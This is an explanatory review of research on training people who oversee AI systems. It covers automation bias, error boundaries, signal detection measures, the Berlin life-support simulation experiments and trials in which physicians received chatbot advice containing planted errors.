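# Training human overseers to anticipate how an AI model fails

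## What it means to know where a model fails

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people review an AI system's output or actions and accept, correct or stop them. The overseer might be a radiologist who reads a head scan alongside a program's estimate of the chance of a bleed, a software engineer who checks the changes that a coding agent proposes, or a content reviewer who rules on posts that a classifier has flagged. Overseers can discover a system's weaknesses on the job or learn about them beforehand through training. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have tried several ways of providing that training.

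In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people and trains them for. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the program's report on a single patient, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. They need different knowledge, because the safety officer can work with error rates while the radiologist has to judge whether a particular report is wrong. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are usually either experts in the field concerned or oversight specialists trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues count understanding the model's "error modes" among the skills that oversight increasingly requires of both.

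### Why a general warning falls short

Nearly everyone who works with AI has heard that it makes mistakes, but an experiment on electronic prescribing suggests that knowing this helps little. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients. Every case included one medicine that was plainly unsafe for that patient. In some cases the prescribing software correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. In others it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one, and in the rest it gave no alerts.

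The experimenters told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them against the drug reference built into the software. The experimenters did not tell the students which kinds of error the software checked for.

Without alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, and faulty ones raised it to 77.8%. Students also left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of cases with a false alarm, compared with 7.4% without alerts. So most of them followed the software's mistakes, even though they had recently been warned and could find the right answer with one click.

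Every group in the experiment received the warning, and none was told what the software would miss, so the experiment cannot show how much specific knowledge would have helped. If the students had known, for example, that the software overlooked two prescriptions for the same drug under different names, they would have known what to check for. That oversight would be a failure mode, which is a recurring way that a particular system goes wrong under conditions a person can recognise.

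Several terms for the human side of the problem overlap. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it leads to errors of omission and commission. In the prescribing study, a student who missed the unsafe medicine because no alert appeared made an omission error, while one who dropped the safe medicine because of the false alarm made a commission error.

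Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. But more checking does not prevent every error. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

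### Error boundaries and mental models

What the students lacked has a formal definition. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied a simple and common kind of teamwork, in which a model recommends and a person decides. An input x arrives. The model h suggests an action, h(x). The person accepts or overrides the suggestion and then receives a reward, which carries some information about whether trusting the model was a good idea. The model's *error boundary* is a function

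f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

which takes the value T if the model's output is the correct action for x and F if it is not. This differs from the model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one label from the inputs that get another. A program that sorts patients into high and low risk has its decision boundary between those two groups. Its error boundary runs around the patients it puts in the wrong group, whichever group that is.

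The overseer's *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how the system behaves. In its simplest form it is a second function,

m : x′ → {T, F}

which marks the inputs on which the person trusts the model. The input here is x′ and not x because the person may see different things. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed tablets, a fact missing from the electronic record, while the model may have the latest test results. Overreliance happens where m is T and f is F, and underreliance where m is F and f is T. In these terms the job of failure training is to bring m closer to f (and to do it again when an update to the model changes f).

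To find out how people build m, Bansal and colleagues ran a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. The experimenters generated the rule for defects at random, so expertise didn't help. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8, so workers had to learn when Marvin failed to make money.

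Workers did learn, but slowly. In one version, Marvin erred on every small circle, and the paper describes how one worker responded. The worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but kept losing money on small blue ones. After learning about those too, the worker made another mistake on a small red one, and only then began to treat all small circles as suspect. Workers made many wrong decisions for such a simple rule, most of them in the first 45 rounds or so.

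Workers scored higher when a single combination of features described Marvin's failures ("red and square") than when two did ("red and square, or small and circle"). They scored lower as the number of visible features grew, since there were more possible rules to consider. But for a given number of features, adding conditions to a single rule raised scores, because the errors became more specific.

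Consistency mattered at least as much. In the clean version, Marvin failed on every object that fit the rule and on none of the others. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the rule, and on none of the others, the share of workers making the best choice still rose over the rounds. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the others, that share stayed near half and barely improved.

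The payoffs may explain part of this last result. In the clean version, accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule was worth 4 cents a round. With errors on both sides of the boundary, it was worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent. A worker who gave up and pressed "compute" every time lost almost nothing, so the experiment doesn't separate the difficulty of learning the boundary from the weak incentive to learn it.

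The experiment was also small, with 25 workers in each condition, and the experimenters discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as probable spam, which may make the learning look better than it was. Workers got feedback after every decision, whereas a radiologist may learn of a missed bleed days later or never. The workers also found the boundary by losing money, without any teaching, so the experiment shows which boundaries people can pick up on their own and only suggests which ones a teacher could convey. Teaching seems likely to help most where a few rules cover most of a model's errors, and least where the errors are scattered.

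### Sensitivity and suspicion

A course that changes what overseers do may have taught them to tell wrong outputs from right ones, or it may just have made them more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about picking out a signal from noise, distinguishes these two effects, and Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task.

Take an overseer who reviews 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Before any training the overseer rejects 5 of the wrong ones and 5 of the 90 right ones. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects (the hit rate) and F the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects (the false alarm rate). Here H is 5/10 = 0.5 and F is 5/90 ≈ 0.056. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

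d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal (bell) curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so Z(0.5) = 0. About 5.6% of it lies below −1.59, so Z(0.056) ≈ −1.59. The overseer's sensitivity, d′, is then 0 − (−1.59) = 1.59. The other number, c, is the threshold for rejecting. The lower it is, the more readily the overseer rejects something.

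Now send the overseer on one of two imaginary courses.

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | Z(H) | Z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | −1.59 | 1.59 | 0.80 |
| After course A | 8 | 30 | 0.84 | −0.43 | 1.27 | −0.21 |
| After course B | 8 | 5 | 0.84 | −1.59 | 2.43 | 0.38 |

Both courses raise the number of errors caught from 5 to 8, so an evaluation that counted only caught errors would rate them equal. But only course B gave the overseer knowledge of where the model fails. After course A, the overseer is worse than before at telling right from wrong, and catches more errors only by rejecting far more outputs overall. An hour of alarming anecdotes about AI might well have the same effect.

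A study that plants only a few errors can measure sensitivity only roughly. In this example, one fewer catch after course B would lower d′ from 2.43 to 2.12, and catching all 10 errors would make Z(H) infinite, so researchers would have to apply a correction.

Thresholds do move without any change in sensitivity, and overall accuracy may not reveal it. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some of them saw recommendations from the language model GPT-4, which the experimenters had set up to be right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered people's threshold for saying that the theme was there, while neither d′ nor accuracy differed reliably between the groups. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. (A hit in this study meant finding a theme, not catching the AI in an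 error, so it bears on oversight only indirectly.)

How suspicious a person should be of an AI's advice depends on which of them is better at the task. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general readiness to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen results when the person is more accurate.

### What studies measure

Studies of overseers measure three outcomes: whether people can predict which inputs the model will get wrong; whether they override it at the right moments, which d′ measures; and team accuracy, the share of final answers that are right when person and model work together. Success on one does not guarantee success on the next. An overseer may know a weak spot but be too hurried to act on it, or may replace one wrong answer with another.

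The imaginary courses illustrate that second gap. Suppose the overseer replaces each rejected output with their own answer, which is right 70% of the time. Before training, the overseer accepts 85 right outputs and replaces 10 outputs, 7 of them correctly, so the team gets 92 out of 100. After course A, the team gets 60 + 0.7 × 38, or about 87, which is worse than the 90 the model would get alone. After course B, it gets 85 + 0.7 × 13, or about 94. Course A would improve on the team's score before training only if the overseer's own answers were right more than about 89% of the time.

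*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment that showed something like this gap. Its 72 participants guessed from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw the model's confidence score with each prediction. The score helped them trust the model in the right cases, but the joint decisions did not become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may need knowledge of their own that makes up for the model's errors. With nine people in each of eight conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Still, the Marvin game could not have shown the problem at all, because its "compute" button made every override correct.

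### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

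Neither article specifies how to test an overseer's understanding. Knowledge of specific failure modes fits naturally under "limitations". Awareness of automation bias is a much weaker requirement. The students in the prescribing experiment already had something close to it, since they had heard that the alerts could be wrong and that they should double-check. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

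As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that amends the Act, delays them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The same law softened the general duty of AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amended Act uses the words "known limitations and failure modes" in a rule about what an original provider must tell a company that takes over its role, but that rule does not mention overseers.

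What the training should contain is still an open question. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) made one concrete proposal, which was to train people with both accurate and inaccurate AI so that a system failure does not make the team fail. It listed this idea among the gaps in research.

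## Practising with a faulty decision aid: the Berlin life-support experiments

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology had tried something close to the National Academies' proposal long before 2022. They trained students on a decision aid that sometimes failed, then recorded how the students coped when it failed again. The task was simulated and the aid's mistakes were scripted, but the experiments compared people who had only heard that a system fails with people who had seen it fail. The prescribing study could not make this comparison.

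### The simulated cabin

All the experiments used a simulation called AutoCAMS, in which one person monitors the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within set limits. They run by themselves until something breaks, such as a valve leaking or a sensor failing. The operator then has to work out the cause, order the right repair, and keep the affected subsystem under control for the 60 seconds that the repair takes. Throughout, the operator also has to log a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

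An automated aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) makes this easier. It has an alarm function, which alerts the operator to a fault, and a diagnostic function, which names the cause and in most versions lists the steps to take. The operator can make an omission error if the alarm misses a fault, or a commission error if the diagnosis is wrong.

Operators can always check AFIRA's diagnosis against the tank levels, the flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and it disappears again after 10 seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know what each operator looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

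Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, give the fullest description of the method. Each fault has its own symptoms. Two to four readings are enough to confirm most diagnoses, while the most complex faults also require the operator to try out a control and see what happens. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings each diagnosis called for, and then calculated

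verification score = necessary readings opened ÷ all necessary readings

An operator who opens three of four necessary readings scores 0.75. For the most complex faults, the score also includes the trial interventions. This measure is better than asking people how carefully they checked, since they may misremember or exaggerate. Its weakness is that a reading counts as checked once it appears on the screen, even if the operator didn't take it in.

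### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported the first experiment in 2006, and *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarised it. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked AFIRA's later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures might occur. But while AFIRA reported no fault, they looked at the readings no more often than the others did, so they still relied on it to alert them to faults.

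In a 2008 follow-up, students who had experienced failures in training again checked more. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid eventually gave one.

The finding about the alarm had come from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner and colleagues tested it by putting missed alarms into the training instead of wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23, because one had not followed the instructions. On the first day, the students practised finding and fixing faults by hand. On the second, they practised with AFIRA for three 20-minute units. The experimenters warned all of them that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it.

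AFIRA then worked perfectly through all ten practice faults for half of the students. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenter asked them to write down every fault and told them after each unit how well they had done.

The test followed on the same day and lasted 100 minutes. AFIRA handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

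In the quiet periods before the first nine faults, the students who had practised with missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 in the warned-only group. At the first missed alarm, 80% of the warned-only group and 18.2% of the practised group failed to notice the fault before conditions in the cabin became critical. At the second, the rates were nearly the same, at 22.2% for the warned-only group and 18.2% for the practised group.

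These percentages come from very few people, with 8 of 10 against 2 of 11 at the first missed alarm and 2 of 9 against 2 of 11 at the second. The first difference is still statistically significant (p < 0.01). The gap probably closed because the warned-only group had by then met a missed alarm too. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. Practice with failures may therefore do little more than make people meet their first failure earlier, which is very useful if they would otherwise meet it in a hospital.

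Practice with missed alarms had no visible effect on how the students treated diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before ordering a repair. This experiment counted every useful reading, so the figure is not comparable with later figures that count only the necessary readings. At the fourteenth fault, 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, at about the same rate in both groups.

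By the fourteenth fault, AFIRA had missed two alarms in both groups, so both had experienced missed alarms. The groups' checking during the first nine faults is therefore better evidence than the later comparison that practice with missed alarms didn't carry over to diagnoses. It is still striking that 74% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis soon after the alarm had failed twice. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

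Bahner and colleagues regard this selectiveness as desirable. An operator who stopped trusting reliable diagnoses because of a faulty alarm would waste effort, and in earlier research by Muir and Moray, distrust spread from one function of a system to another. But practice with one kind of failure leaves people vulnerable to the others, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover failures of every function. AFIRA has two functions, while a coding agent that plans, writes, tests and explains software has many more, and the experiments don't show how finely people would distinguish between them.

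It is also unclear why practice worked. The practised students had learned which part of AFIRA failed and roughly how often, since it missed two faults in ten. The warning gave the other group neither fact. A more precise warning, such as "AFIRA misses about one fault in five", might have closed some of the gap, but no comparison group received one. The experiments therefore show that practice beat a vague warning, but they don't show whether it would beat a precise one, which would cost far less than a simulator.

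### The effect of one early failure

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reported a larger experiment on the effects of a single failure over time. Its 88 engineering students first learned to manage faults by hand and had to pass a test of this. The experimenters then told them that AFIRA was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. This version of AFIRA carried out the whole repair as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis, and its only failures were wrong diagnoses.

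AFIRA got the first diagnosis of the session wrong for half of the students. Anyone who accepted it would soon find out, because the alarm light stays red after a wrong repair. The other half saw no such error at the start. All the students then received either 5 correct diagnoses in a row, over about half an hour, or 20, over about two hours, and then a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that wrong diagnosis.

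| Wrong diagnosis at the start | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

An early failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%, a difference of seven people. By the researchers' test, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 2% of such experiments. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, the figure is about 5%.

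The protection may not last, which the totals don't show. After 5 correct diagnoses, six students were misled in the group without an early failure and none in the group with one. After 20, the groups differed by one student. Groups of 22 are much too small to establish whether the benefit fades or persists. Among students without an early failure, if anything fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after the longer run of correct ones, although the researchers had expected more to do so.

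The results for checking are more encouraging. Among the students who worked with AFIRA for the full two hours, those who experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings before confirming a correct diagnosis. The others opened 92.0%, and the gap showed no sign of closing during that time. The students' ratings of their trust in AFIRA, however, fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly rose again. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one wrong one.

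The students kept checking even as they reported trusting AFIRA again. A trainer who relied on a trust survey would have concluded after two hours that the effect of the training had faded.

### Looking without seeing

Some students checked everything and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues examined such cases in another experiment, in which 56 engineering students worked through five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen managed every fault without help. The other 42 had one of three versions of AFIRA for the middle three blocks. One version only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the steps to take, and the third carried out the steps once the student agreed.

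While AFIRA was right, students using it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for students without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, AFIRA gave a wrong one. Of the 14 students working alone, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly, but 18 of the 42 using AFIRA followed its mistake. Which version they had made no clear difference. The fault was evidently not hard to diagnose, so the wrong advice must have caused the errors, much as the faulty alerts did in the prescribing experiment.

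Of those 18 students, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They may have missed the mistake because they didn't slow down. In the click logs, students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had when AFIRA was right, while students who missed it spent the same time per reading as before.

The researchers examined this directly in the 2010 experiment. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the student then answered questions about what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other 5 had opened them all, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if AFIRA were right, when it was much lower. The fifth student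 knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA, followed it anyway and couldn't clearly explain why. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis were unable to recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Data from four students are weak evidence for it. The students also answered the questions after making their decision, so some may have read the nitrogen flow correctly and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. The timing data from the other experiment favour inattention but don't rule out misremembering.

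In either case, an employer who judged these students by how many readings they opened would have found nothing wrong. Other results from the same laboratory also suggest that how much a person checks is an imperfect guide to whether they will catch an error. In the 2008 experiment with missed alarms, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Bahner and colleagues also found no reliable difference in earlier checking between the students who noticed the first missed alarm and those who overlooked it, although with so few students they could have detected only a large difference.

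### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results seem to conflict with a 2010 review of the whole field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In it, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They report both problems in experts as well as beginners. Manzey also co-authored every Berlin experiment described here, so the apparent conflict is not between rival research groups.

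Failure training reduced the students' errors but did not eliminate them. After practice with missed alarms, 2 of 11 students still overlooked the next missed alarm, and 2 of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis followed another wrong one. Each kind of practice helped only with the kind of failure the students had met, so the rest of their automation bias stayed roughly the same.

What counts as training also matters. The comparison groups were told to be careful, and 8 of 10 warned students still overlooked the first missed alarm. Planted errors also misled physicians who had completed general AI training, as the next section describes. Simple practice may even make matters worse. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a loop in which each correct diagnosis raises trust, greater trust leads to less checking, and less checking has no bad consequences while the aid remains correct. Someone who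 trains for hours on a system that never fails is practising working without checks. A staged failure interrupts that loop. In their 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues suggest that designers of training consider practical experience of failures. They cite the 2010 review in support, so Manzey evidently did not think the review ruled it out.

Attention is the hardest part to reconcile. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias largely to how people distribute their attention, and they find complacency where several tasks compete for it. Experiencing a failure can change what an operator decides to check, but it is less clear that it can make the operator concentrate during the hundredth check of the day. The students who looked at the nitrogen flow without registering it already had the knowledge and the habit that training is supposed to give. Fewer side tasks or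 a display that highlighted the contradiction might have helped them more than further training.

The review's conclusion, read literally, is compatible with the Berlin results. But it would be misleading as advice to an employer, because the students who had experienced a failure handled the next one of the same kind better, at least within a few hours.

### From the laboratory to the job

These students learned something cruder than the error boundary that workers worked out in the Marvin game. They could learn which of AFIRA's functions was unreliable, but the experimenters gave them no rule for telling which faults AFIRA would get wrong. So they checked more overall, which is closer to general suspicion than to knowledge of a failure mode.

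A few clicks in AutoCAMS usually show whether a diagnosis is right, so a wary operator has no need to reject good advice. Even so, students checked less as checking became more laborious. In the 2012 article, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, and the students whose AFIRA automated the most work skipped the most steps on the complex ones. A radiologist or a code reviewer may have no reading that can confirm the answer. If failure training makes such a person more suspicious without saying where to look, the training could have the same result as the imaginary course A, with more errors caught and many more good outputs rejected.

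An overseer also needs to be able to take over when the aid fails. Two hours with AFIRA did not reduce the students' ability to diagnose faults by hand. But students whose AFIRA had carried out the repairs became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range by themselves, while the other students with AFIRA improved. Experience of the aid's failures would not make up for that kind of loss, because an overseer who notices a failure still has to do the aid's job.

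The participants were engineering students, whom Manzey and colleagues consider broadly similar to the people who operate such systems. They worry more about time, because habits that take months or years to form at work have to form within a few hours in a laboratory. Failures were also frequent. In the 2008 test, AFIRA failed on 3 of 14 faults, whereas an overseer at work might see hundreds of correct outputs between errors. In the 2010 experiment, participants had to remember the first failure for at most about two hours before facing the second.

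## General AI training: physicians and planted errors

The Berlin students who coped best had practised with the same aid that later failed them. Staging failures for every system that staff use would be expensive, so a general course is the obvious alternative. Courses in AI literacy teach how language models work, how to write prompts for them and why their answers need checking. These lessons apply to any chatbot but don't describe where a particular one goes wrong. A trial in Pakistan tested how physicians who had taken such a course responded when a chatbot gave them bad advice.

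### Six cases, three planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and Ayesha Ali of Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial with colleagues from June to August 2025. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in the capabilities of large language models, prompt engineering (how to word requests to the models) and critical evaluation of their output. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also required participants to have had hands-on practice in prompting and in evaluating content.

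Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to the registration, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

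The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration, explains that physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps. Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the final diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

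These averages probably understate the effect of a single error, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If this group scored 84.9% on its three cases without errors, the same as the other group's overall average, it must have scored 2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7% on the three with errors to average 73.3% across all six. That is about 23 points lower than on the cases without errors.

### What the trial can show about training

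Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped. A full test would need six groups, and the trial had two.

| | No advice | Correct advice | Advice with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained physicians | Not tested | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Untrained physicians | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

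The planted errors lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points after adjustment. The trial doesn't show whether the course reduced this effect. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points, in which case the course halved the damage, or the same 14, in which case it made no difference. The trial does show that a hospital can't treat completion of an AI course as proof that its physicians will catch errors, even errors that their medical training equips them to recognise.

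The researchers chose the planted errors, so they need not resemble the mistakes ChatGPT-4o makes by itself. A physician who knew exactly where that model tends to fail might have looked in the wrong places. The trial is a fair test of critical evaluation, which the course set out to teach, but it could not have detected the benefit of knowing where the model actually fails.

### The benefit of correct advice

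*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a companion trial of 60 LLM-trained physicians in Pakistan, 58 of whom completed it. Physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, and the two groups took about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

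The 14-point loss in the first trial doesn't measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone, because the comparison group had correct advice for all six patients. When the researchers replaced three good recommendations with flawed ones, they took away help as well as adding misinformation. Physicians scored an estimated 61.7% on the flawed cases, well above the 42.6% that unassisted physicians scored in the companion trial. This doesn't mean that flawed advice was better than none, since the two trials had different participants and may have used cases of different difficulty.

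The companion trial can't show that training produced the benefit either, because everyone in it had taken the course. Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. Training might explain why the physicians in Pakistan gained much more, but they may also have had far more room to improve, since their unassisted colleagues scored only 42.6%.

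In both trials, the model alone outscored the physicians who used it. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Some physicians must therefore have ignored good advice or worded their questions in ways that didn't elicit it. A course that made such physicians warier of all the model's output could easily do harm.

### Wrong advice from machines and from people

The Lahore researchers attribute the damage from their planted errors to automation bias, but wrong information may simply impair reasoning whatever its source. The physicians might have done just as badly after reading the same mistakes in a colleague's notes.

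An experiment could decide between the two readings by giving physicians the same wrong advice under different labels. One group would believe that it came from ChatGPT, another would believe that it came from a human specialist, and a third would get no advice. If physicians are biased towards automation, the ChatGPT label should reduce their accuracy more. Sánchez cites an experiment that made the main comparison, attributing the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, which counts against a bias specific to AI advice.

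The distinction affects what a course should teach. If physicians are vulnerable to any confident opinion, lectures on how language models work address the wrong problem. Practice in checking any opinion, whether from a person or an AI, against the patient's findings would be more relevant. Researchers would still have to compare people who had received either kind of teaching with people who had not to learn whether it works.

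Other experiments do include people working without advice, and they show that wrong advice can be worse than none. EndoAI (2026), a news service, reports a trial in which Da Teng and colleagues divided 111 junior medical students into three equal groups. Misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. In the prescribing experiment, faulty alerts likewise led to more errors than no alerts.

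Experience in the field offers some protection. Sánchez describes in detail a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

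| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On images with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points among the least experienced readers and about 37 among the most experienced. Skill at reading mammograms evidently helped, but even the best group misread more than half of these images. As in the Pakistan study, part of the drop may reflect the loss of correct help, especially for beginners who could not have reached 80% by themselves. The opening run of correct suggestions may also have made the readers more trusting.

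A small eye-tracking study that Sánchez also covers avoids the first of these problems. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same kinds of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers were professionals, so ignorance of the subject can't explain why they missed so many.

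### Does a warning help?

The simplest form of AI education is a warning under the chat window. The prescribing experiment could not measure the effect of a warning, because every student received one. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) measured it in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three patients. Each student then read an argument for the opposite diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could switch. Students who saw a prominent warning switched 15.9% of the time, and those who didn't switched 15.3% of the time.

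The students changed their minds so rarely that a warning could hardly have made them more cautious. The researchers had also made every case ambiguous on purpose, so there was no clear error to catch. The experiment shows that the warning didn't change how much the students deferred to ChatGPT, but it didn't test how the warning would affect their ability to spot a plainly wrong diagnosis.

Warnings sometimes change behaviour, but not necessarily for the better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated quantities with help from a language model. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people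 generally did not get better at choosing when to rely on the model. One would expect this result if the measures made people more willing to reject advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

In another 2025 study in the review, Spearing and colleagues gave people a message that discredited AI as a source. The message lowered their general trust in AI, but false claims written by AI influenced their reasoning as much as before. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They think descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, although few studies have tested them.

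A longer explanation did no better in Estonia. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned final-year high school students either to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students reject more of the correct recommendations, according to a University of Warwick summary. This is a worse result than that of the imaginary course A, which at least helped people catch more errors.

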